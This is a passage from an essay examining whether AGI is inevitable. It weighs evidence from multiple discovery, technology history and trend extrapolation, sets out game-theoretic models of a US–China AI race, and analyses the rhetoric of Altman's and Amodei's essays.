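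The same is true of Hall and Héroult. Both lived in industrial economies that had electric generators and uses for cheap metal, and neither faced a ban on smelting aluminium. Their case is good evidence that the process didn't depend on either man, but very little evidence about whether anyone would have found it under quite different laws or incentives, because those hardly differed between the two men. To be inevitable, AGI would have to arrive even if policy changed and particular inventors were lost.

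Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out everything that could have been discovered but never was. Nor does a list of striking cases show how often discoveries are made more than once. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that cover whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, which suggests a risk of being beaten of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model they complete in one database, and 2.9 per cent of the proteins there between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. Formal disputes over who invented something first amounted to only about 0.02 per cent of American patents granted.

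Suppose that a scientist drops a project, and that each year there is a 2 or 3 per cent chance that someone else will publish the idea. The chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is then

(1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.67 or (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The idea would probably still be undiscovered two decades later. Clancy warns that the yearly chance of finding it may rise or fall as knowledge around the idea grows. That chance is also hard to measure over long periods, because others stop looking for a discovery once someone has published it.

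The average discovery is a poor guide to AGI, though, because more people look for what they expect to be important. Clancy describes a study by Hill and Stein that predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before they started. The more promising proteins drew many more research groups, and the most popular cluster had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. An idea with a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year has a 12 per cent chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years. Clancy concludes that the broad outline of scientific and technical knowledge is robust, but the details are not. The important ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect.

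People have long expected AGI to matter enormously, so if it is possible, it probably belongs to the trunk. This supports Barnett and colleagues better than the story of Bell and Gray does. But a promising idea has a high yearly chance of discovery because many groups are free to pursue it. As with the six assassins in Sarajevo, one group may succeed where another fails, but a rule that applied to all of them could make discovery less likely. If such a rule cut the yearly chance from 10 per cent to 2, the chance of 20 years without the discovery would rise from 12 per cent to 67.

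### What prerequisites settle

The fact that inventions depend on earlier ones leaves their order surprisingly open. Lenses have to come before telescopes, and generators before electric lights. These two rules still allow six different orders for the four inventions. Ten separate pairs of this kind, or twenty inventions, would allow

20! / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 quadrillion orders

Real inventions depend on one another much more densely, which leaves far fewer possible orders. But when two inventions don't need each other, either can come first. Drago gives the example of computer security in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize whose title alludes to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination. In principle, people can develop tools for defending computers before tools for attacking them, just as they can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows.

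Prerequisites also only make an invention possible, so Barnett and colleagues need the further claim that somebody then makes it soon. Their main evidence from AI is GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022, which is quick. But the computing power was available because customers had bought the chips, and Nvidia's revenue is a record of those purchases. The example shows how fast a company used the last prerequisite once people had paid for it, but not that people had to pay for it.

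Drago argues that several decisions behind modern AI made little commercial sense at the time. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, although keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. Most people at OpenAI didn't think ChatGPT would succeed, yet its release set off the investment boom. Drago believes these choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

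"Decades" is a guess, since nobody can rerun the 2010s without OpenAI, and someone else might have released a popular chatbot soon afterwards. Barnett and colleagues could also accept this whole account, since they allow that people can hasten or delay a technology. But if a few donors and managers could hasten AGI by decades, other choices could presumably have delayed it by as much. AGI by 2035 would then be contingent, even if AGI is inevitable by 2200.

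The history of technology includes much longer delays. Drago notes that the Greeks had a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. People lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. A defender can always say that some prerequisite was missing during the gap, such as a market or skilled craftsmen, and sometimes this will be true. But unless the defender can name the prerequisites beforehand, the claim that invention follows quickly once they are in place becomes true by definition.

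### Isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilization had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. According to Barnett and colleagues, both civilizations nevertheless had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. They compare these similarities to the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus evolved independently. Drago replies that evolution also produced spiders with eight eyes, and that many different designs are good enough to survive.

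Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Drago doesn't accept the usual explanation, that they had no animals to pull a cart, because people can push a barrow and the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The Incas, further south, had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The lack of animals to pull carts may matter more than Drago thinks, since a barrow saves much less work than an ox-cart. His example still shows that people can understand a very useful principle for centuries and hardly use it.

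The wheel is even stronger evidence against the claim about order. Barnett and colleagues list both the wheel and zero among the inventions that separate civilizations arrived at. People in the Old World had wheeled vehicles thousands of years before they had zero, whereas Mesoamericans had zero but no working cart until the Spaniards arrived. The two regions had many technologies in common, as Barnett and colleagues say, but didn't get them in the same order.

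A defender could take a longer view and point out that Mexico City is now full of cars. Drago answers that if any delay is acceptable, no evidence could count against the claim. He also distinguishes the spread of a technology from its invention. Mexico got the cart from Spain, so the cart's arrival isn't evidence that Mesoamericans would have developed one themselves.

Even where societies converged independently, they did so slowly. People were writing in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC but not in Mesoamerica until the first millennium BC, at least two thousand years later. This can reasonably be called convergence in a broad history of civilization. But people alive now mostly need to know whether a serious attempt at restraint would delay AGI by five years or five hundred, and a comparison this coarse can't show that.

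Over shorter periods, separation seems to make people's work diverge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut off scientists on each side from those on the other. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent from its pre-war level, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

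AI companies today read much of the same research and buy similar chips, so they will probably reach similar systems at similar times. Because they follow the same published methods, their results are closer to one experiment than to several. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a fixed order of invention than agreement between the Aztecs and the Spaniards, who were isolated from each other.

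A fixed order of inventions wouldn't show that AGI is one of them. Kelly believes that many inventions are inevitable, but he dismisses superhuman AI in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, that human minds are one unusual kind among many possible minds, and that machines will be better than people at some kinds of thinking without any one machine being better at all of them. General-purpose systems have since improved much faster than Kelly expected, but the essay's logic is sound on this point. The reason to believe that AGI is possible has to come from AI research, not from the history of aluminium and telephones.

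### The argument from trends

Another way to argue for a fixed future is to extend a curve. Fisher and Severini trace the method back to the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

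Vernor Vinge made AI the centre of such arguments. He wrote in the magazine Omni in January 1983, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own" (quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*). Human history would then reach a "singularity", beyond which nobody could understand or predict it. Fisher and Severini report that Vinge thought the process leading to the singularity couldn't yet be predicted, but that this was "not important".

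Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) based its argument mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Four years of that period remain, and the forecast looks much better now than it did for most of the years since.

Vinge also described how he could turn out to be wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever "wake up". But he also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world was in deadly fear of it. He was unsure whether the technology was possible but certain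 that people would build it if it was, much like the forecaster described earlier who gives superintelligence an 80 per cent chance under every policy.

The hardware trend is evidence only that superhuman AI can happen. To argue that it therefore will, Vinge relied on the competitive advantage that each advance in automation gives to whoever makes it. He thought laws against such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

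Ray Kurzweil tried to make the trend itself carry more weight. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow early growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau. The usual formula for such a curve is

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns says that when one technology levels off, another takes over and climbs more steeply, so the whole chain of S-curves adds up to exponential growth. Fisher and Severini explain that he extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, and eventually finds a cosmic purpose in it.

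The physicist Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, objects that whatever grows under competition runs into natural limits or diminishing returns. He argues that the whole chain is also an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken its middle for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

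Data from early in an S-curve can hardly settle this, as the formula shows. When growth has reached a tenth of its ceiling, a pure exponential that started out the same way is only 11 per cent higher. At half the ceiling, it is twice as high. Someone who sees only the early part can't tell where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Modis also had this problem in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 per cent. The American figure has since passed 90.

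Modis's objection shows that a smooth curve isn't a law, and that Kurzweil has to assume a new technology will always take over. It doesn't show that AI will level off before AGI, because the ceiling could be far above human ability.

Somebody also has to pay for the next technology. Fisher and Severini cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, people have to double their research effort every 13 years just to keep progress steady. Kurzweil similarly told Kelly that each further level of AI ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity. A trend that has lasted because people keep spending more on it is weak evidence about what would happen if they decided to spend less. This could change once AI systems do most of the research, but people would still have to decide to let them.

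### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) offers a version of the argument that doesn't need a fixed order, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't matter which machine provides them. It also doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they have it.

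Bostrom supports the conjecture by arguing that even if people neglect a line of research, general progress in science and instruments may eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough, or may open an indirect route to the same capability. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence while the rest of science continues. The ban wouldn't stop development efforts in general, so the conjecture's condition would still hold, and enforcement would probably get harder as computers improved.

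But Bostrom lists two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort. Or people might be able to develop the technology it requires but never do so, even though science continues. A lasting ban would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore can't be used to show that such a ban must fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that no ban will last.

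Bostrom also attaches no date to the conjecture. He points out that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future, just as we may know where a traveller will be in five hours but not in one. He accepts that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all, and that technological development might have forks that lead to quite different systems. He keeps the claim that development ends up in the same place, but gives up the claim that it must follow one course.

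In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy surveys research on innovation and comes to a similar view. He asks whether the same technologies would appear if history started again, as biologists ask whether evolution would produce the same species. He thinks that early accidents have large and lasting effects, and that policy can probably change the timing, sequence and details of technologies a lot. But he suspects that the major ones would eventually appear in some form. If he is right, Barnett and colleagues could still be right about where technology ends up, even though they are wrong about the order.

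### Who claims necessity

Fisher and Severini divide transformationalists into strong and weak camps. Kurzweil is in the strong camp, since he sees the singularity as destiny. They describe Sam Altman as unwavering because in 2021 he called the future "unstoppable". They also put Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, in the strong camp. Suleyman avoids Kurzweil's claims about the universe, but in their reading he treats technology as though it had a fate of its own. Bostrom's conditions put him in the weak camp.

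Vinge is harder to classify. Fisher and Severini class him as strong because he thought his mechanisms were enough to make the transformation inevitable. But in a remark reproduced by Elon University, he called his vision "very narrow" and said only that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, smarter ones would soon follow. He also gave a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" The division sorts people by how certain they are about the future as a whole, but Vinge was certain about one part of it, that nobody would hold back.

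Barnett and colleagues published after Fisher and Severini, but they clearly belong with the strong group. They say the future is fixed only "to a first approximation", which allows for some variation. This supports their best reply to Drago, which is that local differences, such as a society without carts or the loss of Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years, are compatible with convergence on the technologies that matter most. They claim only that people can't forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, and they use this to explain why the world built nuclear weapons but hasn't cloned people.

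Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can decide how useful a technology was after seeing whether anyone developed it. That is a real danger, but they can avoid it by judging usefulness in advance, as Hill and Stein did with proteins. AGI would easily pass such a test, since companies and governments already expect enormous advantages from it. The reply is therefore reasonable, but it changes the argument. Under the new argument, AGI is hard to prevent because of how much people want it and what they fear will happen if a rival gets it first. People can sometimes change such incentives by agreement.

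## The argument that competition leaves no one free to stop

Every AI company might prefer that all of them slowed down, but refuse to slow down alone for fear that the others would carry on. Governments might reason the same way about one another. AGI would then arrive sooner than anyone wanted, because nobody could delay it much by stopping alone. Vinge relied partly on this kind of rivalry, and so do Altman and Amodei. They accept that people choose whether to build AGI, but argue that competition pushes everyone towards building it.

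### The race as a game

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. Each cell in the table shows the result's value to state A, then to state B. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because A would still do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

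Now suppose that winning alone is dangerous too, because the winner might lose control of what it has built. That lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to, say, 2:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back as well. If B races, A still prefers to race. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, since neither state gains by being the only one to change course. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to go off after a hare. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will hold back, then on average

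holding back is worth 3p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

so A should hold back if p is more than one half. In the first game racing was worth 1 + 3p, which is more than 3p however much A trusts B.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to think that racing is worth less than it looks. A state that starts a race may lose it. A race may also cause a war, for example if one nuclear power fears that another is about to gain a decisive advantage. Even the winner may lose control of its superintelligence. People who think these dangers are small will think the first table describes the race, and people who think they are large will favor the second. It is therefore odd to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone while treating it as obvious that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

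But both states have to see the danger. If A's values come from the second table and B's from the first, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. In reply to the claim that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, Borretti argues that if we can understand why it would be catastrophic, so can China. That is plausible, but each government also needs to know that the other has understood the danger.

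Inspections can change the game even if nobody fears losing control. Return to the first table, and suppose that both states agree to hold back. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other state to start racing too. Cheating on a state that keeps the agreement is then worth

4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d

which is less than 3 if d is more than one third. Inspectors who caught only half of all cheats would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If they caught 90 per cent, A would do better to keep the agreement as long as it thought there was more than about a 6 per cent chance that B would keep it too.

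Real inspectors might do much worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge what it can do. Inspectors might also discover cheating too late. Even so, states can improve inspection, so a race that happens because inspection is inadequate isn't inevitable.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model of two states that can each race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost C. They assume that a racing winner keeps control with probability s = 0.85, leaving a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state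 prefers to pause alongside a rival that is pausing if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here L is the chance that the state would lose if both paused, and B is the boost in speed from racing, defined as (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1, L = 0.5, σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

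| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | What two equal states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, and each would do so alone |

If losing control means extinction, a cost of 9 isn't hard to reach, since extinction need only be nine times as bad as supremacy is good. An influential earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman capped the cost at the value of winning. Under that cap, the two states in the table would always stay in the top row.

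The result depends heavily on how large governments believe the risk is. If they put it at 1 per cent instead of 15, and racing still gained them as much speed, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Some officials seem to rate the risk low, or at least lower than the risk of falling behind. Lawfare quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment between AI and people.

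Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite public warnings by leading scientists, opinion polls, the new AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers share safety test results. But President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so official concern can also fall.

Their model also has states of unequal strength. A leader who is likely to win anyway may pause for safety, while a laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake. Both are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly equal. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe, has a similar result. A laggard takes this risk when it is close behind and the two states are very hostile to each other. If they are only moderately hostile, it deploys the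 risky technology only if it catches up.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence safely. The model therefore supports the view that self-interested states could agree to proceed slowly and carefully. It does not show whether they would ever agree to do without superintelligence, which is the main question for anyone who denies that its arrival is inevitable.

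### Competition as selection

Allan Dafoe calls his explanation of why technology looks so determined over centuries "military–economic adaptationism". Some societies adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger in war. They grow, and may conquer or outcompete societies that reject it, while others copy them to survive. After enough time, most of the remaining societies have the technology, including many whose people never wanted it. This explanation doesn't require anyone to reason in terms of game theory.

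Competition is a good reason to expect useful AI to spread. A country whose factories and armies do without it will probably fall behind, and that is enough to explain why governments worry, even if no executives conspired to alarm them. It is less clear that competition favours superintelligence, because competition favours a technology only if it strengthens whoever adopts it. A state that builds a system it can't control has not strengthened itself. If the system destroys both the state and its rivals, no careful society survives to benefit from the mistake.

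No one has yet lost a war or a market for lack of superintelligence. For now, states pursue it because of an expectation about who would benefit, which could be mistaken. An agreement among all the capable states would also relieve the pressure that Dafoe describes, since none of them would lose ground to another by holding back, but an agreement that left one of them out might increase the pressure on the rest.

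### From "others will build it" to "we should"

AI companies use the argument from competition to justify taking part, as Anthropic does with its bet on having safety-focused companies at the frontier. In making that bet, Anthropic only supposes that powerful AI is coming regardless, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, comes much closer to asserting it in his essay of 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

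Amodei writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power. He says the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. Even if the democracies stopped, he can't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop too, because the technology is so valuable and there is no "meaningful enforcement mechanism".

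Amodei therefore allows, at least for the sake of argument, that democracies could stop their own companies. His case rests on what authoritarian states, in practice mostly China, would do and on the present lack of enforcement. These obstacles are serious, but inspections and a shared fear of disaster could reduce them, so they don't support a claim that AGI has been inevitable since the transistor was invented.

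His remedy is to deny authoritarian states the chips and chipmaking equipment they need. This would give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully, and ordinary law could restrain the competition among their companies. He calls this a "slight moderation" and doubts it could last longer, since China would eventually make its own chips.

But if chips are scarce enough to hold back a country that wants them, they may also be scarce enough for inspectors to track under a treaty. A treaty would need much more than a list of chips, including access to American data centres, but China would have consented to it and have less reason to work around it. The few years that Amodei calls slight could also decide whether superintelligence arrives by 2035. By September he was himself calling on AI companies to slow down.

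Denying chips to China may make it keener to race. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which a group of allied countries would build AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became democratic. Those that refused would face a stronger, AI-equipped military. The Chinese government can infer from this plan that losing the race would be very damaging. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this means a larger W, which makes racing more tempting.

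Even if AGI is certain to arrive, it doesn't follow that a careful company should help to build it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if a careless company gets there first and a 10 per cent chance if a careful one does. Only careless companies are in the race. A careful one that joins has a one-in-three chance of winning, so the overall risk becomes

(1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 20) ≈ 16.7 per cent

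Joining has reduced the risk by 3.3 points. But if another competitor makes everybody hurry, and the hurry adds five points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21.7 per cent and the careful company has made things worse. In general, joining helps only if

q × (r₁ − r₂) > h

where q is the careful company's chance of winning, r₁ and r₂ are the risks from a careless and a careful winner, and h is the risk that its entry adds. The premise that AGI is coming regardless says nothing about h.

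The other quantities are uncertain too. A company may start out careful and become less so as it tries to keep up, which would shrink the gap between r₁ and r₂. Its founders might also have done more good by campaigning for regulation or researching safety elsewhere. The formula also leaves out a company's ability to influence the rules for everyone when it is at the frontier, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Amodei says Anthropic has pushed hard for chip controls and regulation, but that American policymakers have largely rejected these proposals.

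There is some reason to think h has been large. Altman proposed OpenAI because he wanted someone other than Google to get to AGI first. Researchers alarmed by how fast OpenAI was moving then left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The wish for a safer leader thus helped create two more competitors, both now at the frontier. If Drago is right about ChatGPT and the investment boom, OpenAI alone sped up AI development a great deal.

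O'Sullivan objects that each company can justify going faster by pointing to a rival who might be less careful, so that "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". This is a weakness in the argument, because several companies can each believe that they are the careful one. When they all join the race for that reason, each gives the others more evidence that it can't be stopped.

Individual researchers also tell themselves that someone else would do their job. This is roughly true of most jobs, but Drago argues that AI is short of people who can meaningfully advance the field. He mentions that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another half a billion. A company wouldn't offer that much for someone it could easily replace, so the excuse is weakest for the researchers whose work matters most.

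### Is China racing?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the US and China were racing to AGI.

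Researchers worried about such talk before ChatGPT existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers both of an actual race and of describing AI development as one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for other descriptions that would encourage countries to work together. They also accepted that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

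In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They argued that its leaders mainly wanted to use AI throughout the economy, that most of its influential policy advisers didn't think AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, the race was among American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the story of a race between the two countries for global dominance largely "a fiction", since a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

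Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to concentrate computing power in one place, which a state project on the American model would require. Transformer also reports that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Opponents of a California bill on safety testing, who were backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, later warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

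These accounts weaken the claim that China will go on to superintelligence whatever America does, but they don't refute it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A government that isn't racing today might also start if an American pause gave it a chance to win. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which is probably as much as the evidence supports. They concluded that the United States should avoid provoking a race. If Chinese leaders come to believe the American story of a race, their belief could help to start one.

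The competition argument is much weaker if the main race is among American companies. Rival companies can't easily trust one another, and a company that slows down alone may lose its investors and staff. But they all answer to one government, which can impose a rule on all of them at once. Amodei's own proposal relies on this. The hard part is persuading Congress and the president, who are listening to arguments about China.

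### How many could build it

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti argues that AI is too centralised to be inevitable. He compares it with the early nuclear age, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb and it would have been much more plausible to argue that nuclear weapons would spread everywhere. Even North Korea eventually built a bomb, whereas Borretti counts only the United States and China as being in the AI race. Amodei may be right that the method is simple, but very few can afford to use it.

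The obvious reply is that more people will be able to afford AI models later. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, an OpenAI employee said the price of AI models had fallen 99 per cent in 18 months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 were within a few per cent of the leading American ones. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, Chinese companies could probably follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and America may be unable to keep a monopoly, just as it couldn't keep one on the atomic bomb.

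The 99 per cent refers to what customers pay to use a model, while Borretti's hundreds of billions are the cost of making a better model than any before it, so falling prices don't mean that leading has become cheap. Following is usually easier than leading, and some of those close behind might slow down without a leader to learn from. If the leading companies stopped, their pursuers could catch up cheaply but would then have to pay for the next advance themselves.

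Still, the reply is right about the longer run. Suppose the cost of training a given system fell tenfold every year. A system that costs $10 billion now, which only a few companies can afford, would cost $10 million in three years, which thousands could afford. A ban that only has to cover a few huge data centres today would by then have to cover many ordinary ones. The concentration Borretti describes is therefore a stronger reason to think governments could stop superintelligence now than to think they could do so in 2050.

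The spread of AI also reduces the reward for coming first, as writers from the Asia Society and the Lowy Institute argued, because the winner's advantage is smaller if a rival can catch up within months. In Roussel and colleagues' model, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9, so they would pause even if losing control would do less harm. The two governments might then reach an agreement more easily, but it would cover fewer of the people able to undermine it.

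## How choice is moved from whether AGI arrives to how it turns out

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good that powerful AI could do, Dario Amodei explains why he had until then talked mostly about its dangers. One reason was that market forces seemed to him to make the basic development of AI and many of its benefits inevitable, unless the risks derailed everything. The risks were not predetermined, and people could do a lot to change them. Alexis de Tocqueville reasoned in much the same way about the spread of democracy in the 1830s.

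Amodei believes that the arrival of AI is settled but its outcome isn't, and he advises people to work on the outcome. His advice could be right even if his belief is wrong, since making AGI safer might be easier than preventing it.

### Two essays by rival chief executives

Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares Amodei's essay with Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published a few weeks earlier. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines how a text's wording and omissions serve its author's position. Altman's essay is about a thousand words of flat statements, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett read each one separately, then looked for what they had in common despite the difference in style.

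Barkett found four rhetorical operations in both. In one, "self-exemption", the writer denies being a prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but then predicts the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. In another, "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a risk and immediately explains why people will overcome it. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. In a third, "implicit indispensability", the writer describes a future that people can reach only through companies like the writer's, without mentioning competitors, revenue or investors.

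The remaining operation, "teleological naturalization", matters most for the inevitability claim. It presents AGI as the next stage of history rather than the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett comments that a path implies a destination that exists before anyone decides to walk there. Altman also writes that "we" have figured out, after thousands of years of discovery, how to melt sand and turn it into computer chips that can run AI. He sums up the field's recent history in three words, "deep learning worked", which leave out everyone who chose to pursue and fund it.

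These readings are plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people could decline to pave a path that is paved with human will. The essay's forecast is stronger evidence. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, quotes Altman as writing that it is "possible" that superintelligence will come within a few thousand days. Altman added that it might take longer but that he was confident we would get there, so he hedged only the date. In a later essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that technological progress "will keep accelerating", that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and that the world would become rich enough to consider new policies. The essay treats the policies as something people choose, but not the acceleration.

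Barkett's main evidence from Amodei concerns a trend toward liberal democracy, not the arrival of AGI. Amodei argues that simple moral intuitions lead eventually to democracy and the rule of law, that this is "where humanity was already headed", and that AI offers a way to get there faster. He calls this a statistical tendency "if not" an inevitability. His remark about leverage is much better evidence that he thought AI itself was coming anyway.

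Perhaps no optimistic essay could pass Barkett's tests, since one that ignores the risks would count as hype and one that discusses them would count as absorbing them into an optimistic story. Barkett answers that a genuine qualification narrows the claims that follow it, whereas Amodei's preface leaves his as sweeping as before. But Amodei also discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments, and these seem to restrain his forecast. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, though he is open to the idea of a thousand years' worth in that time.

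Barkett infers from the similarity of the essays that the companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way, because rivals would otherwise have good reason to sound different. Two essays are weak support for that inference, and Barkett admits that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness. Amodei also worked at OpenAI before he helped to found Anthropic, so he and Altman had been exposed to many of the same influences. They may also both sincerely believe what they wrote. Barkett accepts that reading the essays can't show whether they persuaded anyone.

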